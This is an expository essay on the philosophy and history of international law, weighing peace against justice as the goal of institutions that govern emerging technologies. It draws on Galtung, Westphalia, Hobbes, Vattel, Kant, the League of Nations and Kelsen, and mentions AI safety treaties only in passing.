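# Peace or justice as the primary goal of international institutions that govern emerging technologies

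## What "peace", "justice" and "primary goal" mean

International institutions are the treaties, organisations and courts through which states make rules for one another. Some of those rules concern emerging technologies, meaning new technologies whose dangers and benefits cross borders, such as nuclear weapons in the 1940s and artificial intelligence (AI) now. Philosophers of international law disagree about what such institutions are for. On the peace-first view, institutions should pursue justice only as far as peace allows. On the justice-first view, justice is the goal that justifies having international institutions at all, and peace matters mainly as part of justice or a means to it.

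Both camps would accept a fair treaty that also prevents war, but they disagree about cases like the following. Three states possess a technology that could kill millions of people, and a dozen others could build it within a few years. The three offer a treaty under which every other state renounces the technology and admits inspectors, while they keep what they have and face no inspections. They will sign nothing else. All sides agree that war becomes much more likely if the dozen build the technology. Accepting the treaty would make people safer but create a lasting rank order among states. If the dozen refuse, they keep their claim to equal treatment, but everyone is in more danger, including people who had no part in the decision.

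Real treaties contain bargains of this sort. In *Introduction—Justice and/or Peace?*, from the 2013 volume *Justice and Peace*, Hellmann reports the legal scholar Stefan Kadelbach's point that international organisations reflect differences in power and that some treaties write inequalities into law. The usual defence is that keeping to old rules helps to avoid conflict. Kadelbach answers that a legal order cannot guarantee peaceful coexistence while its justice is in dispute.

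### Consent and enforcement

The three states can set their terms because of how treaties are made. Delegates negotiate a text, governments sign it, and most then ratify it at home, often after a vote in parliament. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the rules for adopting, amending and interpreting treaties. Under its Article 34, a treaty does not bind a state that has not consented to it. This principle of state consent means that no majority can impose an equal treaty on the three.

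The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Philosophy of International Law* sets out limits to the role of state consent. Under the general understanding, no member can leave the United Nations unilaterally. Customary law, which develops from what states do and accept as law, binds newly independent states that never had a chance to agree to it. No state may exempt itself from the prohibitions on torture, genocide and apartheid.

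Enforcement of international law is weak because there is no world police force, and states have traditionally relied on self-help, such as sanctions or force in self-defence. The United Nations Security Council can order measures, including military action, that bind every member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. International courts depend on the consent of the states that appear before them. States nonetheless keep most of their obligations most of the time, as the lawyer Louis Henkin wrote in 1979 in a line that scholars still quote. One enforcement mechanism is "outcasting", in which the members of an arrangement deny its benefits to a state that breaks the rules. It presumably works least well against the states whose cooperation the others most need, which are often the strong ones.

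When nobody can force the parties to a treaty to comply, they want evidence that the others are complying. Verification is the process of checking this, for example by inspection or satellite photography. AI safety measures are rules meant to prevent severe harm from AI: limits on training (the process that gives a system its abilities), testing before release, monitoring of systems in use, and arrangements for shutting a system down. A treaty containing such rules would also need verification, but checks thorough enough to reassure a rival could expose commercial or military secrets.

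### Two definitions of peace

Negative peace is the absence of armed conflict. Positive peace also requires relations free of oppression and severe deprivation. The terms come largely from the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung. In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (1969), Galtung criticized the narrow idea of violence as intentional bodily harm. If peace is only the absence of such violence, he argued, then highly unacceptable social orders count as peaceful, and a person who holds up peace as an ideal rejects too little.

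Galtung's remedy was to widen the definition of violence to include anything that keeps people's physical or mental condition below what it could be. By this definition, a death from tuberculosis today involves violence because medicine could prevent it, whereas a death from the disease in the eighteenth century did not, because it was probably unavoidable. He used the term "structural violence" for harm that arises from unequal power and resources without an identifiable attacker. He also called it social injustice, so its absence is social justice, which he understood as an egalitarian distribution of power and resources. Galtung used "positive peace" only for the absence of structural violence, but later writers generally use it for the absence of both direct and structural violence.

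Under the wide definition, much of the conflict between peace and justice disappears, because justice is part of what "peace" means. The three states cannot say that their treaty secures peace at some cost to justice, because a treaty that entrenches domination has not secured peace. This definition is attractive as a criticism of the powerful, but it gives little help to a delegate who has to vote. The delegate must still choose between two parts of peace, and Galtung declined to rank them, holding that neither has priority in time, logic or value. He also recognized that someone who could right a social wrong only through violence, and who therefore does nothing, may in effect support the injustice.

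The wide definition has another drawback. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pacifism* entry records an objection from the peace and conflict scholars Davenport, Melander and Regan that positive peace is too broad and vague for empirical work, since it includes economic equality and environmental sustainability, among other things. It also ties peace to a contested, egalitarian theory of justice. Asking whether peace or justice should come first only makes sense if one can be achieved without the other, so the dispute is best stated with "peace" in the negative sense.

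Peace in that sense can be dreadful. Rousseau compared the calm of absolute rule to that of Ulysses and his companions in the cave of the Cyclops, waiting to be eaten. Such peace can also be precarious, as it was in the Cold War, when each side held back out of fear. Conditions like these can be peaceful under the narrow definition and still be wrong.

### Justice, and how legitimacy differs from it

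Justice means that people, or states, receive what they are due. The Institutes of Justinian, a sixth-century codification of Roman law, defines it as the constant will "to render to each his due", a definition philosophers still quote. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* entry explains, this distinguishes justice from charity. People can demand what they are due instead of having to beg for it, and whoever withholds it wrongs them.

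For treaties, three parts of justice matter most. Basic human rights protect individuals against the gravest threats to life, body and welfare. Judging whether a treaty respects them requires looking at how each person fares, but not comparing people with one another. Distributive justice concerns who receives which benefits and burdens, and judging it usually requires comparison. Procedural justice concerns how the parties reach a decision, for example whether everyone affected had an adequate chance to make their case. The treaty that the three states offer might violate nobody's basic human rights, and might even protect them by making war less likely, but it fails badly on distribution. Its procedure is also poor if the three states wrote the text and the others could only accept or reject it.

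How badly the treaty fails on distribution depends on questions that philosophers have not settled. Thomas Nagel and others hold that the principles of distributive justice apply only among people who share a state and its coercive laws. If so, inequality between a citizen of one of the three and a citizen of one of the dozen may be regrettable but not unjust. It also matters whether the claims belong to states or to people. Equal shares for every state would give Iceland as much as India, which looks fair if the claims belong to states but very unfair if they belong to people. Justice also has a conservative side, which is to protect expectations people formed under existing rules. If the three developed the technology lawfully, they can argue that the treaty would take something they are entitled to.

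An institution is legitimate if it has the right to rule, or at least a claim to obedience or respect. It can be legitimate without being fully just. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) explains what the right to rule involves. The institution's officials are morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and those subject to the rules have moral reasons to comply, or not to obstruct, that do not depend on whether they like a particular rule. For example, a club member who has agreed to follow the rules has a moral reason to follow even a silly one.

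Buchanan and Keohane give two reasons for not requiring full justice of a legitimate institution. First, people disagree so much about justice that the requirement would prevent them from jointly supporting any institution, however useful. Second, even if they agreed, withholding support from every imperfect institution would be self-defeating, because progress towards justice needs institutions that work. Some philosophers link the two ideas more closely and define legitimacy as a minimal level of justice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* entry, which lists Buchanan's own earlier work among the examples.

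State consent also does not settle whether an institution is legitimate. Many consenting governments are undemocratic and violate the rights of the people they speak for, so Buchanan and Keohane find it hard to see how their consent could give an institution the right to rule. The dozen's acceptance would make the unequal treaty legally binding on them, but it might not give the treaty's inspectorate a moral claim on their citizens.

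### Four things "primary" can mean

Calling peace or justice the primary goal can mean at least four things, which lead to different treaties. Suppose delegates give two draft treaties separate scores from 0 to 100 for how much each reduces the danger of war (*P*) and how justly it treats everyone concerned (*J*). Draft A scores 80 for peace and 10 for justice, and Draft B scores 79 for peace and 60 for justice.

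Lexical priority is a ranking in which no gain in the lower goal can make up for any loss in the higher one. If peace has lexical priority over justice, A is better than B whenever *P* is higher for A, and *J* only breaks ties. Draft A therefore ranks higher, and it would still do so if B scored 100 for justice. A treaty based on this principle would grant the three states every privilege they asked for, as long as each concession lowered the danger of war even slightly.

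A lexical order is named after the ordering of words in a dictionary, where the second letter counts only if the first letters are the same. Rawls (1999) used such an order in *A Theory of Justice* to place equal liberty above the principle that governs economic inequality, but he was wary of it. He pointed out that the higher principle must make definite demands that an institution can meet in full, or the lower one never comes into play. Peace as a general goal seems to fail that test, because the danger of war never falls to zero and an institution could always do more to reduce it before considering justice. A defender could substitute a fixed demand, such as that no party attacks another, but Rawls also remarked that a lexical order is in general not strictly correct and is at best a useful approximation under special conditions.

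Saying that peace has greater weight is a weaker claim. Peace might count three times as much as justice, so that the delegates compare totals of 3*P* + *J*. Draft A then scores 250 and draft B scores 297, so B wins even though peace is still the weightier goal. On this reading, the dozen could let the three keep their arsenals in return for a large fall in the danger of war, but refuse the same terms for a trivial fall. The weights can also vary. Rawls used curves that join combinations judged equally good to show how someone might require larger and larger gains in one value for each further loss of the other as the other grows scarce. He worried about where the weights come from, because he thought that rational discussion ends when two people balance the same principles differently and neither can give a reason.

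A side constraint limits how one may pursue a goal and is not itself weighed against other considerations. The idea comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* describes his view that there are things no one may do to individuals, even for the sake of very valuable outcomes. For example, a treaty might let its inspectors use any effective method except torturing suspected smugglers, and negotiators would reject a draft without that exception before scoring its other merits. Giving lexical priority to the goal of preventing torture is different, because torturing one person could serve that goal if it saved ten others from torture, and the constraint would still forbid it. Under Steven Ratner's standard of "thin justice", a rule should advance peace, which is the goal, and not interfere with basic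 human rights, which is the constraint. Peace can also be the constraint. An institution might, for instance, seek fairer shares of a technology by every means short of force.

Finally, "primary" can mean first in time. A treaty might freeze the spread of the technology this year and commit the parties to negotiate over sharing its benefits within five years. That order doesn't imply that peace is worth more. Someone who thinks justice is more important may still want the freeze first, believing that a war would wreck any chance of a fair settlement. But the later stage may never arrive, because once the dozen have renounced the technology, the three have what they wanted and little reason to hurry.

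On the peace-first view, institutions should pursue justice "only as far as peace allows", which is most naturally read as a side constraint or a lexical ranking. The justice-first view is mainly a claim about what justifies institutions, so a person can hold it and still think institutions should pursue peace before justice.

### Equal or ranked, dependent or separate

Hellmann sorts the possible positions by whether peace and justice matter equally or one matters more, and by whether they depend on each other or are independent. Independent goals can still go together, as health and wealth often do, though Hellmann treats independence as a case in which one must choose between them. Peace may depend on justice because it includes justice by definition, as in Galtung's wide sense, or because people with grievances eventually fight.

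Galtung treats peace and justice as equal and separable. He holds that direct and structural violence are logically independent, and that removing one does not take precedence over removing the other. Harald Müller, a contributor to the 2013 volume, also keeps peace and justice distinct. He defines justice by commonly agreed standards of distribution, and peace as safety from deliberate physical harm by those who hold or seek political power. He warns that conflicting claims to justice can drive political conflict.

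If peace and justice are equal goals and each needs the other, the three states pose a partly false choice, since a treaty that humiliates most of its members will not keep the peace for long. Kadelbach's answer to the defenders of old inequalities suggests the same. But this is a prediction, and a delegate would want to know how long the peace would last, because thirty years without a catastrophic war is worth a great deal even if the treaty then collapses.

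Those who rank peace and justice often argue that one depends on the other but not the reverse. An argument for putting peace first can start from the fact that war destroys the courts, schools and hospitals through which people receive what they are due. Allen Buchanan, by contrast, holds that justice already includes most of what matters in peace. Rainer Forst, another contributor to the volume, calls justice a basic demand and peace a value that justice qualifies, because every person has a basic right to demand a justification for the order they live under. Applied to the treaty of the three, that right would oblige them to justify their exemption to the people who must live without one, and their refusal to sign anything else would not count as a justification.

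## 1648 to 1795: peace settlements, Hobbes, Vattel and Kant

The delegates who ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648 made peace even though they could not justify their terms to each other on religion, the matter that divided them most. Catholics and Protestants each believed the other side was wrong about God. The war had begun in 1618, when Ferdinand II, a Catholic, tried to enforce religious uniformity on the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of largely autonomous territories covering most of Central Europe. Sweden and France later intervened, and according to the Library of Congress's *The Peace of Westphalia* (2017), the war killed nearly 20 percent of Germany's population.

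The Peace of Westphalia consists of two treaties. The emperor's envoys negotiated one with Sweden at Osnabrück and the other with France at Münster. The Osnabrück treaty contains the main terms on religion.

### Westphalia: a peace without a verdict

Article II of the Peace of Westphalia grants "perpetual oblivion and amnesty" for every hostile act by either side, before and during the war (German History in Documents and Images translation). It requires no admission of fault and bars later claims for what the enemy did. The negotiators also had to settle a dispute over a title, because Bavaria had acquired the Palatine family's place among the electors, the princes who chose the emperor. They let Bavaria keep the place without ruling on who deserved it, and created an eighth one for the Palatine heir "in the interests of public peace".

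The burdens of this amnesty fell unevenly. Under Article IV, the emperor's own hereditary subjects could return home with their lives and honour intact, but any property they had lost before they sided with Sweden or France stayed with its new owners. Sweden, which had a large army in Germany, received half of Pomerania, and seven of the Empire's regional groupings had to raise 5 million thalers before the soldiers would leave.

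Article V set January 1, 1624 as the reference date for religious property. Whoever held a church estate on that day would keep it until the two sides reached an agreement about religion, or permanently if they never did. An abbey that changed hands in 1625 therefore had to be returned, but not one that changed hands in 1623. Courts could not have settled whose theology was true, but they could apply this rule by finding out who held an abbey on that day, regardless of who had the better title.

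The treaty applied the same year, 1624, to worship. Protestants under a Catholic ruler could continue to practise their religion if they had done so, publicly or privately, at any time that year. Section 34 of Article V gives other dissenters liberty of conscience, worship at home and access to services nearby, and section 35 opens guilds, inheritances, hospitals and graveyards to them on equal terms. This wording is milder than the Library of Congress's description, which says princes could still make these subjects conform. Their position was still insecure, since section 36 provides for subjects whose lord orders them to emigrate.

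The parity rules covered political power. Augsburg and three other cities had to divide their public offices equally between the two religions. When members of the Diet, the Empire's assembly, split into a Catholic and a Protestant party, they could settle the dispute only by amicable agreement, not by majority vote. This protected the weaker side and gave each side a veto. The settlement was also illiberal in some respects. Magistrates had to suppress any preaching or writing that cast doubt on it, and Article VII allowed no religion in the Empire beyond the Catholic, Lutheran and Reformed.

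In a chapter on these settlements in *Justice and Peace* (2013), by Diawara, Doyle and colleagues, the historian Luise Schorn-Schütte argues, according to Hellmann's summary, that religious peace worked by "freezing" the conflict. Lawyers turned questions of faith into questions of law, and everyone regarded the result as provisional until Christians found the true religious solution. Nobody accepted religious plurality as good in itself. The treaty repeatedly refers to a future agreement about religion, which supports this reading. Dingel's *Religionsfrieden* also supports it, finding that the religious peaces of early modern Europe generally kept the aim of reuniting Christianity.

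Schorn-Schütte also doubts that 1648 founded the modern system of sovereign states. She argues that parity was a balance inside the Empire and that scholars should not extend it to relations between states, which still depended largely on patronage, friendship and personal networks. The treaty's terms offer some support for her view, since they gave the Empire's princes much less than sovereignty. The princes gained the right to make foreign alliances, but not against the emperor, the Empire or the treaty, and they had to respect religious rights that foreign crowns had promised to defend.

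Westphalia is encouraging but mixed evidence that peace can come first. The settlement governed the Empire's politics for more than 150 years, much longer than one would expect if Kadelbach were right that a legal order cannot keep the peace while its justice is in dispute. But it did not bring the general peace people had hoped for, because France and Spain failed to come to terms, according to the German regional authority LWL. The negotiators left open who was right about God and who was to blame for the war, but they specified what each party could claim from then on and required "precise and mutual equality" between princes of both religions. Someone who puts justice first can therefore reply that the peace lasted because its procedures were fair.

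### Hobbes: no justice without a common power

The Westphalian negotiators avoided a verdict because they had no judge whom both sides would accept. Three years later, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes based a general theory on the lack of such a judge in *Leviathan*.

Hobbes begins by claiming that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or with the help of allies. Nobody is therefore safe through strength alone. People who want the same thing become enemies. Each knows that the others may attack, so it is reasonable to strike first, and some people also fight for reputation. Where no common power keeps everyone in awe, the result is war, by which Hobbes means a known readiness to fight, even when nobody is fighting. Peace in his sense requires some assurance that fighting will not start, so it is more demanding than negative peace and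 would exclude the Cold War.

Hobbes argues that nothing can be unjust in such a condition. He uses the old definition of justice as giving each person their own against those who think justice comes first. If no power secures anyone's possessions, nobody has anything of their own, so nobody can wrong another by taking things.

Hobbes holds that people can still discover laws of conduct by reason. The first is to seek peace as far as there is hope of it, and to use every advantage of war when there is none. The second is to give up one's right to all things if others do the same. The third is to keep agreements, and Hobbes defines injustice as breaking one. But an agreement that neither side has yet performed becomes void on any reasonable suspicion that the other will cheat. Little can therefore count as unjust until some power can threaten cheats with a punishment greater than their gain.

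Hobbes claims that justice depends on peace, but he need not think that peace is worth more than justice. On his view, if delegates scored a treaty separately for peace and for justice, the justice score would be meaningless until some power had secured the peace.

Hobbes thinks a few obligations bind even before any such power exists. A captive who promises a ransom must pay it, and a weaker prince who accepts a bad peace from a stronger one out of fear must keep it, unless a new cause of fear arises. On this view, the dozen states would have to honour the unequal treaty even if they signed it because they were afraid of war.

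In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that without a state, equity and gratitude are only qualities that dispose people to peace, and that it takes a sovereign to declare what they require. Subjects therefore have no independent standard of justice by which to condemn the sovereign's laws. Hobbes accepts this in chapter 30, *Of the Office of the Sovereign Representative*, where he writes that "no law can be unjust". In the same chapter, though, he tells sovereigns to give rich and poor equal justice, because he thinks unequal treatment endangers peace. When the great go unpunished, they grow insolent, and people come to hate them and eventually pull them down, even if the state falls too.

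It is doubtful that Hobbes's argument for a sovereign carries over from persons to states. He describes kings as gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another, and he holds that the law of nations is the law of nature applied to sovereigns, with no court except conscience. Yet he does not call for a sovereign over the sovereigns, because he thinks kings who stand ready for war protect the industry of their subjects, who are therefore spared the misery of individuals without a government.

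The premise of equality also fits states badly. A weak man can kill a strong one in his sleep, but a small state has rarely had a comparable way to destroy a large one. States also keep most of their treaties with no power above them, which is hard to square with Hobbes's claim that mutual promises fail on suspicion in that condition. He partly answers this in his reply to the "fool" who sees no reason to keep a promise when breaking it would benefit him. Hobbes argues that nobody survives a state of war without allies, and that a known cheat can find allies only by their mistake. Outcasting, in which states deny a rule-breaker the benefits of cooperation, works in much the same way.

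A technology that could kill millions of people would strengthen the analogy between states and individuals. Hobbes tolerated armed rivalry between states because their subjects could still work in safety behind the forts, and such a technology would remove that safety. It might also give a small state the means to destroy a large one. But the stronger analogy would also support a stronger conclusion, that there should be a power able to compel every state, including the three that want to keep the technology. A treaty that leaves those three beyond anyone's reach does not meet Hobbes's condition for security, so someone who cites him in its favour is using his account of the problem without his solution.

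### Vattel: both sides count as just

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel published *The Law of Nations* in 1758. He thought human nature was the opposite of what Hobbes had described. In the last of the work's four books, *Of the Restoration of Peace; and of Embassies*, he defines peace as the state in which everyone quietly enjoys their rights or argues about them amicably, and he considers this the natural condition of a rational being. He also thought that justice between states exists whether or not anyone can enforce it.

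Vattel accordingly starts his third book, on war, from strict justice. A sovereign who fights without a lawful cause has no rights in the war. Each of his hostile acts is a crime, and he must return what he has taken and pay for the damage. But Vattel then asks who is to apply this rule, since sovereign states have no superior. Each side will insist that it is in the right and treat the enemy as robbers whom all nations should punish. The war becomes bloodier and harder to end, and neutral states are drawn in. Nobody can be sure of owning anything taken in war, since the loser can always claim it back as stolen.

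Vattel therefore separates two kinds of law. The "necessary" law of nations is strict justice, and it binds each sovereign's conscience. The "voluntary" law governs what states may demand of one another, and its first rule on war is that a regular war counts as just on both sides with respect to its effects. A war is regular if sovereigns wage it with the proper formalities, such as a declaration, and keep to the accepted rules of fighting. The law then permits both sides the same conduct. Historians call this belligerent equality, and *Early Modern Sources of the Regular War Tradition* treats it as a central difference between this approach and the older just war doctrine.

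Suppose one kingdom invades another without good reason, observes the formalities of war, and conquers a province. Under Vattel's voluntary law the conquest is valid and other states may deal with the conqueror as the owner, even though strict justice would leave the province with the victim. The victim cannot complain of a breach of the law of nations, and its only recourse, in Vattel's words, "lies in victory or an accommodation".

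In exchange, everyone gets some limits on how wars are fought and a way to end them. Enemies can sign a peace without first agreeing on who was the criminal, much as they did in 1648. Neutrals can stay out of the war, and borders can be settled. The wronged party benefits too, because its soldiers are safer as prisoners if the enemy doesn't regard them as bandits. Vattel compares the rule to a time limit on lawsuits for debt. A debtor who uses the limit to avoid paying still does wrong, but the law allows it because endless litigation would be worse.

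Unlike a time limit on debts, which does not reward anyone for creating a new debt, Vattel's rule gives a ruler one more reason to attempt a conquest, because he knows it will give good title. The rule may make each war less terrible but wars more frequent. Vattel's case for it mainly concerns wars already under way and does not weigh these two effects against each other. Whether the rule serves peace seems to depend on that balance, because if it encourages enough wars, the victim gives up a just claim and gets no safer world in return.

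Vattel gave the cause of a war some weight. He acknowledged that states had sometimes disputed a conqueror's title where the war lacked "any plausible pretext". *Regular War and Resort to Force in the Enlightenment* connects his and the German philosopher Christian Wolff's views of just cause with the custom of publishing war manifestos. A ruler had to give plausible reasons in the language of the law of nations. This was a real requirement, though most rulers could presumably meet it with skilled drafting.

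Vattel is careful of sovereignty, but he gives state consent less weight than one might expect. He says that nations must accept the voluntary law, and that their consent can be presumed because the law of nature obliges them to give it. The legal scholar Martti Koskenniemi, in a passage reproduced in Legal Anthology's *The Law of Nations*, finds a related difficulty in Vattel's account of treaties. When morality and public law conflict, Vattel leaves each state to follow its own conscience. This works only if states act in good faith, and without that assumption the system looks like a justification for whatever they do.

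### Kant: lasting peace must rest on right

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant scornfully called Vattel and his predecessors Grotius and Pufendorf "sorry comforters". Rulers quoted them to justify attacks, he wrote, but no state had ever given up a war because of their arguments. He nonetheless shared their starting point. Without a judge, Kant held, neither side in a war can declare the other an unjust enemy, and the outcome decides the matter as if it were a judgment of God. He also agreed with Hobbes that a condition without common laws is one of war even when nobody is fighting. But he argued that states have a duty to leave that condition, and that victory in battle cannot show who was in the right.

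Kant wrote the essay in the form of a treaty. Six preliminary articles remove causes of war and mistrust:

1. No peace treaty may contain a secret reservation for a future war.
2. No state may acquire another by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift.
3. Standing armies shall disappear in time.
4. No state may run up debts for its quarrels abroad.
5. No state may interfere by force in the constitution or government of another.
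6. No state at war may use methods, such as assassination or incitement to treason, that would make trust impossible afterwards.

Kant wanted the first, fifth and sixth articles to take effect at once. The other three allow delay where haste would defeat their purpose. For instance, a state that had taken over another before the rule existed could postpone restoring the other's freedom, but not indefinitely. This resembles the Westphalian reference date, since the ban covers future acquisitions and leaves existing ones in place for a while, but Kant still required states to restore the freedom they had taken.

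Kant's three definitive articles are meant to make peace last. The first requires every state to be a republic, by which Kant meant representative government with separate legislative and executive powers. He argued that citizens will hesitate to vote for a war they must fight and pay for, whereas a monarch can declare one on a whim and give up none of his own comforts. The second founds the law of nations on a federation of free states. The third gives every person a right of hospitality, meaning a right to visit a foreign country without being treated as an enemy. The country may turn visitors away if doing so won't cause their death. Kant used this article to condemn the European colonial powers for treating visits to foreign peoples as equivalent to conquering them.

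Unlike a peace treaty, which ends one war, the federation in the second article would seek to end all wars, but it would have no power to coerce its members. Kant says that the rational course is for states to submit to common enforceable laws and form a world republic, just as individuals form a state. Because states refuse, he accepts a league as a "negative surrogate". Elsewhere he warns that a single world monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy, and scholars still dispute what he regarded as the ideal. A follower of Hobbes would object that a league without force is just a set of promises. Kant's argument depends on his hopeful prediction that the league would grow around a powerful republic, and that trade and the exhausting cost of war would push states in the same direction.

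Kant made his plainest case that peace must rest on right in the appendix to *Perpetual Peace*. A politician who treats peace as a technical problem must guess which arrangement will produce it, and the historical evidence conflicts. Kant recommended beginning with right, a condition in which public laws secure everyone's freedom. Echoing the Gospel, he wrote that peace will come by itself to those who first seek justice.

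Kant then took up the Latin maxim *fiat iustitia, pereat mundus*, "let justice be done, though the world perish", the motto of the sixteenth-century emperor Ferdinand I. Taken literally, it requires the dozen states to refuse the unequal treaty whatever happens to everyone else. Kant defended the maxim but changed its meaning. In his paraphrase, justice shall reign even if all the rogues in the world perish because of it, and he argued that having fewer wicked people would not end the world. He added that the maxim obliges those in power not to deny or reduce anyone's rights out of dislike or pity, but does not entitle people to press their own rights with the utmost rigour.

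This reading makes the maxim much less alarming, largely because nobody has to choose between justice and the lives of the innocent if only rogues perish. Kant thought that evil tends to destroy itself and that justice and peace converge in the long run. The paraphrase offers little help to someone who expects a just refusal to end in a catastrophic war. Kant's more useful point is that a state may delay reforming an unjust constitution if immediate reform would expose it to conquest by its neighbours.

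Both camps can therefore quote Kant accurately. Those who put justice first can cite his demand that all politics bend the knee before right, and Rainer Forst takes from him the idea that a universal system of law is the precondition of lasting peace. Those who put peace first can cite the preliminary articles, the ban on forcing even a bad government to change, and a line in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that calls lasting peace the entire final end of the doctrine of right. Hans Kelsen also looked to law to secure peace in the 1940s. On balance Kant belongs with the justice-first side, since he held that right justifies the league and that peace without right is only a truce. But he often put measures for peace first in time, and by "right" he meant equal freedom under law. The three definitive articles do not guarantee anyone a fair share of wealth or anything else.

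Kant proposed a test that delegates could apply to the treaty of the three states. A policy that affects other people's rights is wrong if admitting it in public would make it fail. The three states would pass because they announce their terms openly. Kant recognized this gap in the test, remarking that whoever has decisive power has no need to hide their intentions.

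## 1919 to 1945: the League, Kelsen and the United Nations Charter

Governments first tried something like Kant's league of free states in 1920, after a war that had killed roughly nine million soldiers. The Covenant, the founding treaty of the League of Nations, opens by naming its aims as international cooperation and "international peace and security". The same sentence lists justice as one of the means to peace, which members would achieve by accepting obligations not to go to war, by dealing openly and justly with one another, and by "the maintenance of justice".

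### The League and the Kellogg–Briand Pact

League members promised to respect one another's territory. They also promised to take any serious dispute to arbitration, a court or the League's Council, and to wait three months after the result before fighting. If a member broke these promises by going to war, the others had to cut off trade and finance with it at once, and the Council could recommend military action.

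The League Covenant left room for lawful war. If two members quarrelled over a port, for example, and the rest of the Council could not agree unanimously on a report, Article 15 let members take whatever action they thought necessary for "right and justice". When the procedure for keeping the peace failed, each state could therefore fight for what it believed it was owed.

The League's worst failures came where the promises did apply. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and left the League after the other members condemned it. When Italy invaded Abyssinia (now Ethiopia) in 1935, the League imposed economic sanctions but left out oil. Britain and France did not want a war with Italy and hoped for its help against Germany. Their caution put peace first, in a sense, but it failed even at that, since Abyssinia lost its independence and Italy sided with Germany anyway.

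The Kellogg–Briand Pact, which fifteen states signed in August 1928, formally closed the gap in the Covenant. The parties renounced war as an instrument of national policy and agreed to settle their disputes only by peaceful means. But the Pact had no court, no sanctions and no body to decide who had broken it, and eleven years later its signatories were fighting the Second World War.

Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro nonetheless defend the Pact, and *Hans Kelsen and Nuremberg*, by García Pascual and García Sáez, summarizes their work. Before the Pact, a state conquered territory about once every ten months, and afterwards about once every four years. The average area taken each year fell from 295,486 square kilometres to 14,950. Hathaway and Shapiro argue that this happened because conquest stopped giving valid legal title. Under Vattel's rule, other states could treat a conqueror as the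 owner, but after 1945 the Allies used the Pact as the reference point for restoring territory the Axis powers had annexed.

If this is right, Vattel's rule probably encouraged wars, and refusing to recognize conquests served both peace and justice. But the figures cannot establish the cause, because nuclear weapons, the end of the European empires and the United Nations Charter all date from the same period, and each could have made conquest rarer.

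### Kelsen: a court before a government

After the Nazis came to power in Germany, the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen taught in Geneva from 1933 to 1940 and watched the League decline. He then fled to the United States and published *Peace Through Law* there in 1944. He thought war was mass murder and the greatest disgrace of his culture, but he regarded preventing it as largely a problem of legal technique.

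Kelsen thought little of the Pact because he believed that law is inherently coercive. A legal order forbids private force and authorizes force as a penalty, so in international law every war must be either a crime or a punishment for one. He compared aggression and the war fought against it to murder and capital punishment. He thought banning war without providing another sanction was like removing an organ without knowing its function. He also criticized the Covenant for asking members to disarm while expecting them to defend each other, since no international force existed to protect a disarmed state.

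If every war is either a crime or a punishment, someone has to decide which it is. Under customary law, the injured state decides for itself whether another has wronged it, and then carries out the penalty. Kelsen called this the most serious technical defect of international law. He also classed as technical defects three features of war as a sanction that most people would call injustices: it punishes whole populations for what their leaders did, it applies whether or not anyone was at fault, and its severity is unrelated to the offence.

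His remedy was a permanent court with compulsory jurisdiction, meaning that a member could not refuse to appear before it. In principle he favoured a world state with its own parliament and army, but he expected one only at the end of a long process. He had several reasons for starting with the court:

- Applying a law has two stages, finding that someone broke it and carrying out the penalty. States might hand the first to an impartial body long before they would accept a world police force for the second.
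- States that would never let a majority on the League's Council bind them had accepted majority decisions by judges without difficulty.
- Within countries, courts came before legislatures. As Patrono (2014), in *Hans Kelsen*, reports, Kelsen noted that "parliament" originally meant a court, and he expected international law to centralize in the same order.

The court would hear every dispute, including those that governments prefer to call political. Any state could join by accepting the court's jurisdiction without reservations, and Kelsen wanted both the winners and the losers of the war to join. Until a police force existed, states would carry out the judgments under the supervision of a council. *The international judiciary as the functional center of universal law* (von Bernstorff, 2010) describes a blueprint in which the great powers sit on this council, so they would supply the force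 but would not decide whom to use it against. The court would also try individuals. Kelsen held that individuals, rather than states, commit crimes, and that punishing the guilty officials would spare their populations.

Kelsen could point out that the League's modest successes came mainly in disputes that went to arbitration or to a court. But states chose which disputes to submit, and presumably chose ones they could accept losing. That record gives little reason to think that Japan would have obeyed a ruling to give up Manchuria. The historical argument has a similar weakness, because a medieval court did not usually have to enforce its judgment against a party stronger than everyone else.

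### How doubt about justice supports peace

Kelsen thought the Covenant misused the word "justice" and should have used it less and been drafted more carefully. His criticism rested on a theory of knowledge, which held that legal science can establish whether a rule is valid, by tracing it to the higher rules that authorize it, but that no science can establish whether the rule is just. In his view, judgments of justice express values, which rest partly on emotion.

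One conception of international justice gives every people the right to govern itself. Another, the Nazi doctrine of *Lebensraum*, or living space, gave supposedly superior nations the right to take land from others. Kelsen, a Jewish refugee, detested the Nazi doctrine, but in 1941 he still maintained that reason could not settle the conflict between the two.

Kelsen argued that an international institution should aim at peace rather than justice. States disagree about what justice requires, and in his view no scientific method can show which of them is right. If an institution's purpose is justice, each state will therefore read its own conception into that purpose and may fight for it. Peace is easier to identify, because everyone can see whether people are using violence against one another. If people still want to speak of international justice, Kelsen argued, they should mean "peace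 guaranteed by law".

Von Bernstorff notes that Kelsen expected only relative peace, since his legal order would still use force against lawbreakers. Kelsen's goal is close to negative peace, with an exception for lawful punishment. Like Hobbes, he thought that appeals to justice cannot settle disputes without an authority to rule on them, but he wanted that authority to be a judge rather than a sovereign.

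Kelsen's scepticism about justice does not prove that peace matters more. If science cannot show that self-government is better than conquest, it cannot show that peace is better than war either. Kelsen accepted this in part, presenting his choice of pacifism over imperialism as a preference. His scepticism does support a more practical claim, that states with opposed ideas of justice can more easily agree to stop fighting than agree on who deserves what, and can more easily check whether they have kept the agreement. The negotiators at Westphalia had relied on much the same idea, although they did not doubt that one religion was true.

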